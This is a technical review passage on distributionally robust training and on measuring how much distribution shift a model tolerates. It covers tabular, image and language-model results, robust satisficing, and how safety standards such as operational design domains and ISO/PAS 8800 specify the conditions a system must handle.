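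A more realistic opponent may also help. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) builds the ambiguity set with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to produce data like its training examples. The opponent can then search for harmful distributions among those that are plausible under that model. On test sets with several sizes of shift, this method did best, and KL and Wasserstein training also beat ordinary training. The paper credits the robust objective with a 39.7% improvement over ordinary training on generated data, so the generated data alone do not explain the gain. Wasserstein training was the weakest of the robust methods, perhaps because it relies on rough approximations.

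In finance, Guo's portfolios with a fixed radius and with a learned radius both beat an equal split among the stocks and a strategy that treated its forecasts as correct. The learned radius had slightly lower returns than the fixed one but a slightly better worst month. Guo chose the settings on an earlier period, using a score that combined average loss, tail loss, calibration and the size of the radius. Results from one market and one test period are weak evidence of how the method would do in a crisis unlike any in that earlier period.

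### A comparison from October 2026

The largest recent gains come from Kim and colleagues, who adapted TabPFN, a network pretrained on a vast number of synthetic tables. TabPFN predicts the outcome for a new row by comparing it with labelled rows and giving the most similar ones the most weight. In their simulation, when the new row came from a rare group, only 23% of this weight went to rows from the same group. After robust training, the figure was 56%. The training changes only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the network.

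They tested both versions of their method: group DRO on clusters, and mixing predictions from several subsets of the data, with small movements of the inputs. GEORGE, an older method, also runs group DRO on clusters but trains an ordinary neural network. In the table, a group consists of people who share an outcome and the value of an attribute such as sex. The mean gives each group equal weight. The last two columns come from a test on census incomes that moved the model between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

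| Method | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst group | New state, mean | New state, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN | 73.8 | 47.9 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| GEORGE | 72.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN, robust, clusters | 79.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| TabPFN, robust, subsets | 79.1 | 69.3 | 79.2 | 71.9 |

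Robust training raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points on the five datasets. The objective accounts for most of the gain, since ordinary fine-tuning of the same 8,320 parameters reached only 47.3%. But each dataset supplies both the training and the test data, so the test changes how much each group counts, not where the data come from. On data from a new state, the gains shrank to between 4 and 8 points. GEORGE was barely better there than an ordinary neural network on the worst group, and 3.6 points worse on the mean.

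The averages also hide failures. The version with clusters lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4% on the shift from Massachusetts to Michigan, and from 77.0% to 70.9% within Massachusetts. TabPFN already did well on the worst group in Massachusetts, so it had less room to improve there.

The mean can rise even if the model makes more mistakes overall. Suppose 10% of people have a high income. One model errs on 2% of the others and 60% of high earners, while a second errs on 15% of the others and 20% of high earners. If both groups count equally, the first model's accuracy is 69% and the second's is 82.5%. On the actual population, the first model's accuracy is 92.2% and the second's is 84.5%. The higher means in the table therefore do not rule out that robust training lowered accuracy on the original mix.

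For the second version, Kim and colleagues set the size of the ambiguity set by trying limits from 0 to 1 on input movement in one dataset. Worst-group accuracy on the validation data was about 70.4% at every limit, so they used 0.2 everywhere. The number of clusters mattered far more. Average worst-group accuracy fell from 72.6% with two clusters per outcome, the number selected using a standard measure of how well clusters separate, to 61.4% with eight.

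### Images and the case for broader data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, one of two older benchmarks that shaped opinion on robust training for images. DomainBed trains models on images from some styles or sources and tests them on images from another. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one point on average.

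*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. Group DRO scored 68.4% on the new hospital's slides, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. On online comments, where the test contained the same groups as the training data, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%. We would expect this difference from the theory, because group DRO trains against the worst mixture of the training hospitals, and a new hospital with its own scanner and stains may not resemble any such mixture.

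More recent gains on images also come mostly from tests that change the mix of known categories, as with Waterbirds. Feoktistov and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, removed up to 98% of the images in one of them from the training and validation data, and tested on equal numbers of both. The ALSO method beat the other methods, especially when one class had at least 30 times as many training images as the other.

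Many image recognition researchers believe that broader training data improve robustness more than any change in the training objective. In Namkoong's summary of this view, "only larger training data" provides robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that most techniques designed for robustness gave no protection against natural shifts, but larger and more varied training sets often helped.

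Radford, Kim and colleagues made the case much stronger in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP and an ordinary network trained on ImageNet both had 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, CLIP scored 88.9% and the ordinary network 37.7%. Retraining the last layer for robustness to backgrounds had barely helped on ImageNet-R.

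CLIP differed from the ordinary network in several ways, any of which could explain its greater robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes one at a time, including the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective. The variety of the training data explained nearly all of the gain in robustness.

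One explanation is that broad data make the shift smaller. The internet contains many paintings and cartoons, so ImageNet-R is much less unusual for CLIP than for a network trained only on photographs. The argument for broad data is therefore weaker for safety-critical systems, whose worst conditions may be rare on the internet or absent from it. Namkoong adds that collecting data is expensive, so engineers still need to know which data to collect.

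Broad pretraining has also helped less with tables. In a study of 20 models and 261,000 configurations, Zeng and colleagues trained classifiers on large language models' internal representations of census records. These classifiers did not consistently beat tree ensembles. A model can learn from internet text that English matters for some jobs, but not whether a particular person speaks it. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, pretraining alone raised worst-group accuracy by only 2 points over XGBoost, while the robust objective added more than 20. Pretraining and robust training can therefore work together, at least when the mix of groups changes.

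### Language models

For language models, robust training first attracted wide attention as a way to choose pretraining data. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source, such as web pages, books and code. Ordinary group DRO would favour text that no model can predict. If one source consisted of random serial numbers, its loss would stay high and it would eventually get almost all the weight. DoReMi therefore compares each source's loss $L_g(\theta)$ with that of a reference model:

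$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g \left(L_g(\theta) - L_g^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. Serial numbers have a high loss under both models, so the difference is near zero and they get little weight. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model with the robust objective and record the average weight of each source.
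3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on a mix with those weights.

Xie and colleagues used DoReMi with models of 280 million parameters to choose the data mix for a model of 8 billion. The larger model's average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mix, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The opponent could choose any mix of sources, so there was no radius. The tests measured general ability rather than performance after a particular shift, so the result mainly concerns efficiency. However, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) later found in *Aioli* that no existing method for choosing the mix, including DoReMi, consistently beat taking equal amounts from each source.

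Robust methods for preferences address a shift more directly. After pretraining, developers often train a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with the loss

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

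Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model, before this training, assigns to it. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

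People disagree about which answer is better, and training on the average loss favours the majority. If 90% of the annotators prefer short answers and 10% prefer long ones, the model learns to give short answers. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO to this loss, using an algorithm like that of Sagawa and colleagues. They tested the method on survey questions about global issues, grouping people by country. It improved results for the worst-off group and reduced the differences between groups. As in other forms of group DRO, the list of groups, rather than a radius, determines which shifts the training covers. A country missing from the list is protected only if its people's opinions resemble a mixture of those in the listed countries.

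In *Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) train against the worst distribution within a set distance of the preference data, without using groups. Their KL version weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, the same form as the KL weights for ordinary examples. Their Wasserstein version adds a penalty equal to the radius times the root-mean-square slope of the loss, which approximates the worst case when the order-2 Wasserstein radius is small. In practice, the developer tunes the temperature $\tau$ or the strength of the slope penalty rather than deriving it from a measured change in people's preferences.

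One experiment compared standard DPO with two robust versions. It computed preferences from a mix of two scoring functions, then changed the mix for the test. This is a conditional shift, because the preferred answer can change while the prompts stay the same. Both robust versions held up better than standard DPO as the mix moved away from the one used in training. The direction of change was known in this controlled test, but real users in another country may differ in ways that no mix of the two scores describes.

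### Where the gains occur

The next table lists the main comparisons by kind of shift. Gains and losses are in percentage points of accuracy, measured on the worst group when the data is divided into groups.

| Shift | Source | Data used for tuning | Ordinary baseline | Effect of robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of groups | Kim and colleagues, five datasets | Same source, with inferred groups | Same pretrained network | +21 to +25 |
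| Mix of groups | WILDS, online comments | Same source, with known groups | Same kind of network | +14 |
| New state | Kim and colleagues, census incomes | Original states, with inferred groups | Same pretrained network | +4 to +8 |
| New state, city or year, mostly conditional | Liu and colleagues, August 2025 | Original place or year | Tuned networks and tree ensembles | No overall gain |
| New hospital | WILDS, tissue slides | A further hospital | Same kind of network | −2 |

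The choice of baseline explains part of the difference between the rows. Kim and colleagues' strongest results compare two objectives on the same network, which isolates the effect of the objective. An engineer choosing a system also has to compare the robust model with the best ordinary model of any class, as the WhyShift testbed does. But the baseline doesn't explain the whole difference. GEORGE and the ordinary neural network in Kim and colleagues' study belong to the same class, and GEORGE's 18-point advantage on the five datasets almost disappeared in a new state.

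Within a single study, the results can depend on which data is used for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings using labelled data from Puerto Rico instead of California, robust methods did markedly better, and so did tree ensembles. Zeng and colleagues also found that a few labelled examples from the target could make a large difference. But an engineer who has such examples can use them to retrain the model or to look for a missing column, as in the Puerto Rican case, and choosing the right ambiguity set then matters much less.

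## Measuring how far a trained model can be pushed

An engineer with no data from the deployment site can still ask how large a shift would make a finished model unacceptable. To answer this, the engineer sets the largest tolerable loss and looks for the smallest shift that pushes the model's loss above that limit. This reverses the approach of robust training, which fixes the size of the shift and considers the worst loss it could cause.

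In the two-group example, the first classifier errs on 2% of group A and 30% of group B. If B makes up a share $b$ of the cases, the classifier's overall error is $2\% + 28\% \times b$. If the highest tolerable error is 10%, the classifier reaches that limit at $b = 8/28$, or about 29%, compared with B's 10% share of the training data. The second classifier's error is $5\% + 7\% \times b$, so it reaches the limit when B makes up about 71% of the cases.

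The tolerance affects which classifier looks safer. Both have an error of 6% when B supplies one case in seven. The first classifier withstands the larger shift if the tolerance is below 6%, and the second does if it is above 6%. If the tolerance is above 12%, no change in the mix can raise the second classifier's error above the tolerance.

### The smallest harmful reweighting

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, developed such a measure for statistical findings, such as the estimated effect of a drug. They look for the distribution closest to the training distribution $P$ at which the estimate $T$ falls to zero:

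$$s = \sup_Q \left\{ e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)} : T(Q) = 0 \right\}$$

An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift could change the sign of the finding, and a value of 0 means no reweighting could. For a classifier, $T$ can be the tolerable error minus the actual error.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to the cost $R$ of a decision or prediction. Their measure is the divergence itself:

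$$I_y = \inf_Q \left\{ \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y \right\}$$

Here $y$ is the tolerable cost. For any $Q$ that reaches it, and any number $a \ge 0$,

$$a y \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[aR] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{aR}\right]$$

where the second step is Jensen's inequality. The divergence is therefore at least $ay - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{aR}]$, and the best choice of $a$ makes the two sides equal. A computer only has to search for one number. The closest harmful distribution has weights proportional to $e^{aR}$, the same form as in robust training with a KL ball. With the ten losses used earlier (2, 1, 0.5 and seven of 0.1), $a = 1$ raises the average from 0.42 to 0.98 at a divergence of 0.31 nats. If 0.98 is the tolerable loss, 0.31 nats is the breaking point.

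The result depends heavily on what the opponent may change. With a tolerable error of 10%, the two classifiers have these breaking points:

| What may change | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of groups | 0.13 nats (s = 0.87) | 1.08 nats (s = 0.34) |
| Weight of every single case | 0.023 nats (s = 0.98) | 0.014 nats (s = 0.99) |

If the opponent can reweight individual cases, it only has to make the existing mistakes about twice as common. The classifier with the lower average error then looks safer, as it does in robust training with such weights.

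Gupta and Rothenhäusler's directional s-value avoids this by letting the distribution of one chosen variable change while the distribution of everything else given that variable stays the same. In the first row of the table, that variable is group membership. They computed both the general and directional s-values for Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same fitted slope and p-value. The general s-values were 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. When only the input's distribution could change, the first fell to 0 and the second stayed at 0.63. The points in the second dataset lie on a curve that rises and then falls, so a sample with more points from the falling part could have no upward slope.

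Breaking points that only a large shift would reach are hard to estimate because they depend on rare, very high losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that if losses have a tail like that of an exponential distribution, the estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the sample size $n$ only for moderate tolerances. If the tolerance is four times the average loss, any estimation method needs at least 16 times as much data to halve the error, instead of four times.

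### Breaking points and later performance

Namkoong and colleagues tested whether the measure identifies models that fail later. They trained three models on 2015 survey data to predict whether a low-income person had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They set the tolerable error at 44%, about three times the error in 2015, and let only a few variables shift, such as health status and employment.

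| Model | Error in 2015 | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (a tree ensemble) | 14.9% | 0.64 nats |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 nats |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 nats |

Over the following years, LightGBM's accuracy dropped substantially, while the other two models held steady. LightGBM had relied too much on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a great deal. The measure therefore identified the fragile model, while the error rates from 2015 did not. But the gaps between the models' breaking points were a poor guide to the gaps in their later accuracy. The random forest's breaking point is much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet its later accuracy was similar to logistic regression's. These breaking points assume a tolerance of 44% error, which few users would accept, but LightGBM also came last at every other tolerance tested,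 from 28% to 50%.

A second test compared ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A policy learned by trial and error had the lowest average cost, 1,869, while a simple rule based on urgency and service speed averaged 1,904. When the tolerable cost was set at about twice the learned policy's average, the simple rule had a slightly higher breaking point, 0.236 nats versus 0.225, and the gap widened at higher tolerances. The simple rule was also more robust in simulations of changes such as a sudden surge in arrivals.

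### Shifts that an expert can judge

A KL divergence cannot describe inputs missing from the data. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the opponent move examples as well as reweight them, with a separate penalty for each. If the penalty on movement is infinite, the paper's measure reduces to the two measures above. The user must set both penalties, which means deciding how much movement counts as the same size of shift as a given amount of reweighting.

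*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) instead describes the shift as a change in a named mechanism. In its main example, half of all patients are sick, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model that uses the order as a sign of disease depends on the doctors' habits. The paper represents a change in those habits as a number $\delta$ added to the log-odds of ordering the test, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of an order.

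Suppose a crude model predicts disease whenever a doctor has ordered the test, and the tolerable error is 31%. Each of the following changes is enough to reach it:

| Change in ordering | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| More tests for everyone ($\delta = 1$) | 50% | 88% | 31% |
| Fewer tests for everyone ($\delta = -1$) | 12% | 50% | 31% |
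| More for the healthy, fewer for the sick | 31% | 69% | 31% |

A doctor can judge whether a new guideline might raise testing this much. The change in the last row is the smallest, but few hospitals would adopt such a policy deliberately. If nothing limits the shift, the worst case in the example of Thams and colleagues is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They show that searching for the worst 20% of cases within each type of patient leads to the same absurd policy. An engineer who names the mechanism that changes can rule this policy out.

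Thams and colleagues limit the size of $\delta$ and search for the worst loss within that limit, so an engineer has to repeat the search with several limits to find a breaking point. To make the search fast, they approximate the loss by a quadratic curve:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta G + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 H$$

For a uniform change in testing, the slope $G$ is the covariance between the loss and whether a test was ordered, computed among patients with the same disease status and then averaged across statuses. If the model does worse on tested patients than on untested ones with the same status, more testing raises the loss. The engineer can estimate $G$ and the curvature $H$ from the training data, but the approximation is reliable only for small shifts.

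They also tested a classifier that predicts gender from artificial photographs of faces, letting 31 probabilities change, such as the share of older women who are bald. A shift of size 2 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and one of size 8 lowered it by 23 points. In one typical shift of size 2, the share of older women who are bald rose from 5% to 11%. None of 400 random shifts of size 2 lowered accuracy as much as that one.

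### Training for a target loss

The reversed question can also guide training. Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing*, have the designer choose a target loss $\tau$ somewhat above the lowest loss achievable on the training data. Training then looks for the model with the smallest $k$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, \xi)] \le \tau + k\, W_1(Q, \hat{P}_n) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q$$

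The number $k$, called the fragility, limits how fast the loss may rise above the target as the shift grows. The condition has no radius because it covers every distribution and allows a higher loss for more distant ones.

In the example with loss $|1 - xz|$, every training example has $z = 1$, so the training loss is $1 - x$, and a shift of size $W$ can raise it by at most $xW$. If the designer tolerates a training loss of $\varepsilon$ (less than 1), $x$ must be at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The fragility equals $x$, so training sets $x$ to the smallest allowed value, $1 - \varepsilon$. The chosen $x$ therefore changes smoothly with the tolerance, whereas with a fixed radius it jumps from 1 to 0. The table gives the loss for other values of $z$ in use.

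| $z$ in use | $\varepsilon = 0$ ($x = 1$) | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ ($x = 0.75$) | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ ($x = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.50 |

However, robust satisficing does not offer new decisions. Wang, Ran and colleagues prove in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing* that, for convex problems with a Wasserstein distance, the two methods give the same solution when the radius and target are chosen suitably. In the example, the matching radius for $x = 0.5$ is 1, where all decisions tie. In practice, the methods differ in how the designer chooses a setting.

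### When a target does better than a radius

In August 2026, Li and colleagues compared the two methods given the same partial knowledge. Suppose the designer knows the direction of the shift but must guess its size. Robust training uses the guess as its radius, while robust satisficing sets its target to the loss the ordinary model would have after the guessed shift.

If the designer expects $z$ to rise by 0.5, the radius is 0.5 and robust training chooses $x = 1$. The ordinary model would have a loss of 0.5 after that shift, so robust satisficing chooses $x = 0.5$. If $z$ in fact rises by 2, the losses are 2 for robust training and 0.5 for robust satisficing. If it rises by only 0.25, the losses are 0.25 and 0.375, respectively.

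Alongside their 2026 bound for robust training, Li and colleagues give one for robust satisficing, in which the shift adds $kW$ and the tolerance adds $\varepsilon$. Comparing the two, they find that robust satisficing has the advantage, apart from sampling error, if

$$\frac{\text{guessed size}}{\text{true size}} \le 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss. With $k$ at half of $L$, the guess must be no more than half the true size. The advantage therefore comes from knowing the direction and badly underestimating the size. If the shift happens to run in the direction that harms the ordinary model most, robust training has the better bound unless the guess is far too small.

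In simulations of a newsvendor selling two products, robust satisficing generally had a higher loss than ordinary training when the designer knew only the size of the shift, while robust training stayed competitive. In another test, ten stores faced rising demand and paid 30 per unit for emergency orders. Robust satisficing had lower costs than robust training when the designer greatly underestimated the rise. When the designer overestimated it, the result depended on the price of ordering in advance. At 5 per unit, robust training led the stores to buy far too much stock, but at 20 it could end up cheaper than robust satisficing.

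*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) reports a similar pattern for sequential decisions, including simulated insulin dosing. A distributionally robust method could do better than the satisficing method when its ambiguity set matched the range of the shift, but it did worse when the estimate of that range was too high or too low.

Evidence from machine learning is more limited. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites tests on well-known datasets in which satisficing generally beat robust optimisation when cross-validation set the target and the radius. Like any result based on cross-validation, this provides little evidence about performance under shift. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* adapts the method to neural networks and needs about as much computation per step as ordinary training. It reports better results on minority and worst-off groups without losing overall accuracy, in tests that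 include rare image classes, misleading correlations and natural shifts in tabular data.

### Deciding whether the breaking point is far enough away

With the reversal, users choose a tolerable level of loss, which many people can judge, instead of a radius, which almost nobody can. A hospital manager can say what error rate is tolerable, and safety standards set limits for some kinds of harm. But someone still has to decide whether the breaking point is far enough away. For users who want a cut-off, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they add that the threshold should depend on the expected shift. This cut-off is equivalent to a radius of $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ nats, exactly the size of the shift from a 90/10 mix to an even one. By that standard, the first classifier is unstable and the second is stable, but a clinic whose patients come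 almost entirely from group B would need a stricter standard.

Sometimes the breaking point is so extreme that the decision is easy. Namkoong and colleagues compare their measure to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer. Sceptics could blame an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, but its influence would have to be implausibly strong to explain the data. A 29% share for group B is not as implausible, so the engineer would need to know how much the population varies.

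A divergence also measures only the size of a shift, not whether it does harm, so harmless changes can exceed the breaking point. Suppose a hospital raises the share of scans from a new machine from 10% to 50%, and the first classifier reads both machines' scans equally well. The shift is 0.51 nats, almost four times the classifier's breaking point of 0.13 nats for the mix of groups, but the error does not change. An alarm set at the breaking point would go off needlessly. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found this weakness in a shift score for tissue images. The score registers changes in scanners or staining without indicating whether they affect the model's performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports harmless shifts in data on incomes and hospital readmissions, and proposes adding a second signal that estimates the change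 in accuracy directly.

Naming the mechanisms that might change reduces this problem, because the engineer can see which change harms the model's performance and in which direction. But Thams and colleagues warn that the method can create false confidence if the engineer names the wrong changes. It also works only for recorded variables. For the income model trained in California, an engineer could have tested shifts in age, occupation and education without finding the main weakness, because the dataset had no column for English proficiency.

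## How safety engineering states the conditions a system must handle

Long before machines learned from data, safety engineers had to state what conditions a machine must withstand. They usually start from a list of conditions rather than a distribution and a radius. They then decide how much harm is tolerable under those conditions and give the machine a safe way to stop when it meets a condition that isn't on the list.

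### The operating domain

The list defines the system's operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD). Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, quote the definition in SAE J3016, the car industry's reference for automation terms. It covers the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. An invented list for a robotaxi might look like this:

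| Entry | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|
| Area | Mapped streets inside the city boundary |
| Roads | Paved, speed limit up to 70 km/h, with or without road works |
| Light | Day and night |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour |
| Snow and ice | None |
| Visibility | At least 150 m |
| Other road users | Cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Vehicle | All sensors working |

*Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) describes a real entry of the first kind. The robotaxi company Waymo drew a map for its Denver service that covered most but not all of the city.

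People can read and check such a list. A passenger can see from it that the car should not drive in snow, which nobody could tell from a radius of 0.5 nats. But the list doesn't include how often each condition will occur. Suppose the car misses one stop sign in 100,000 in dry weather and one in 1,000 in permitted rain. If it rains during 2% of the driving, the car misses about 3 signs in 100,000. In a city where it rains during 30% of the driving, it misses about 31 in 100,000 without ever leaving its operating domain.

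The list also doesn't specify which combinations of conditions the system must handle. Dividing each of the eight entries into three levels gives 6,561 combinations, and no team collects plenty of data for all of them. If rain, road works and a cyclist each appear in 5% of the training images, independently of one another, one image in 8,000 contains all three. The list doesn't describe the model's input either. It gives rain in millimetres per hour, while the camera records drops on the lens, spray from the lorry in front and streetlights reflected in the road.

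In the terms of robust training, the list is an ambiguity set without a radius. It contains every distribution that gives all its probability to permitted conditions:

$$\mathcal{Q}_{\text{list}} = \{\, Q : Q(\text{permitted conditions}) = 1 \,\}$$

As in robust optimisation, a model that gets even one permitted image wrong has a worst-case error of 100% over the permitted set. A ball of distributions limits how far the frequencies can shift but doesn't specify which conditions the system must handle, and a usable requirement needs to do both.

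Aviation comes closer to combining them. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe a domain by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, "when relevant", how often the values occur over a period. Their example is a learned component for take-off, with speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the engineers must either exclude those aircraft or raise the limit, for instance to Mach 0.5. There are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the learned model to sea level and above, and the software around it has to handle lower airports.

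Kaakai and colleagues also define novelties, which are cases that satisfy every entry on the list but would fall outside it if the list had one more entry. Volcanic ash would be a novelty for a list that mentions only temperature, pressure and humidity. The same kind of gap caused trouble for the Californian income model, whose data had no column for English.

### Acceptable risk

Engineers turn the list into a requirement by attaching numbers to harm. Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, sets out the usual procedure:

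1. Define the operating domain and divide it into scenarios, such as merging onto a freeway.
2. Find the hazards in each scenario and estimate their likelihood and severity.
3. Identify the level of risk that society accepts.
4. Design the system to stay within that level, and validate that it does.

His example is a lorry on a freeway, with an acceptable risk of one death in $10^8$ hours. Certification rules for large passenger aircraft are stricter, allowing about one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ flight hours for each type of failure.

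Test driving is too slow to confirm such low rates. Even with no deaths, it would take about 300 million hours of driving to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one death per $10^8$ hours. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need 34 years. The result would also hold only for the mix of conditions during those years, so engineers estimate the risk from each scenario and add these risks together.

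The National Academies propose to bring robust learning into this framework, where they say it still has to find its place. Minimising the worst expected loss doesn't settle how much harm an error does or whether the result is good enough. They suggest datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Given a range $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions over the scenarios, training would have to satisfy

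$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \sum_s q_s\, p_s\, h_s \;\le\; R_{\text{tol}}$$

where $q_s$ is the share of time spent in scenario $s$, $p_s$ is the rate of failures there, $h_s$ is the harm per failure and $R_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerable risk. Take a tolerance of one death in $10^8$ hours and these invented figures:

| Scenario | Failures per million hours | Deaths per failure | Deaths per $10^8$ hours | Expected share | Highest share |
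|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 96% | – |
| Heavy rain | 2 | 0.05 | 10 | 3% | 10% |
| Road works | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 1% | 3% |

Under the expected mix, the total is 0.98 deaths in $10^8$ hours, just within the tolerance. If rain and road works both reach their highest shares, the total rises to 2.04. Cutting the failure rates in those two scenarios to a third lowers that total to 0.97, so the system meets the requirement over the whole range.

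Group DRO allows any mix of scenarios, so each scenario would have to meet the tolerance on its own. Failures during road works would have to fall to a twentieth of their present rate, whereas a stated range for the mix would require a much smaller reduction. With a tolerance, the designer also knows when to stop giving up ordinary performance for protection, which partly answers the National Academies' worry about conservatism.

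This is the most sensible way of stating the problem proposed so far, because engineers and regulators can interpret each number in it. But it is a research agenda, and the National Academies note that very few public datasets for safety-critical systems exist. The method also takes the range of distributions as an input, so the highest shares of 10% and 3% in the example have to come from weather records, road authorities or somebody's judgement.

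Dietterich would rather make the mix irrelevant. He wants engineers to collect data deliberately for every scenario and then check that the model behaves sensibly between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples $x_1$ and $x_2$, the check compares the model $f$ with a straight line:

$$\max_{0 \le a \le 1} \left| f(a x_1 + (1-a) x_2) - \left[ a f(x_1) + (1-a) f(x_2) \right] \right|$$

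If the model outputs 1 at the first example and 3 at the second, the straight line between them gives 2 halfway. A model that outputs 7 there has a gap of at least 5 and needs more data between the two examples. Dietterich warns that the methods for computing this gap may not scale to large networks. Good accuracy in every scenario would protect against changes in the mix of scenarios, but not against changes within a scenario, such as more night driving under "heavy rain". Group DRO likewise doesn't protect against changes within a group.

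### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, a full international standard since 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to detect a pedestrian against low sun. The developer must look for conditions that trigger such failures, choose criteria for acceptable risk, and argue that the remaining risk meets them, but the standard doesn't specify how large a distribution shift the system must tolerate.

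ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with learned components. Its first edition, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification, a step below a full standard. Hawkins (2025) works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The developer must define the component's input space twice, once as a list of driving conditions and once in terms of the sensor data, such as image size and resolution. If the component meets its requirements in only part of that space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

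Hawkins's component detects traffic signs. A safety analysis first sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of stop signs the vehicle is expected to encounter in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one of them. This probability, the braking distance and the camera's frame rate then determine the first requirement, that the model must detect a stop sign in the right place in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A second requirement limits false detections, and a third requires the detected position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

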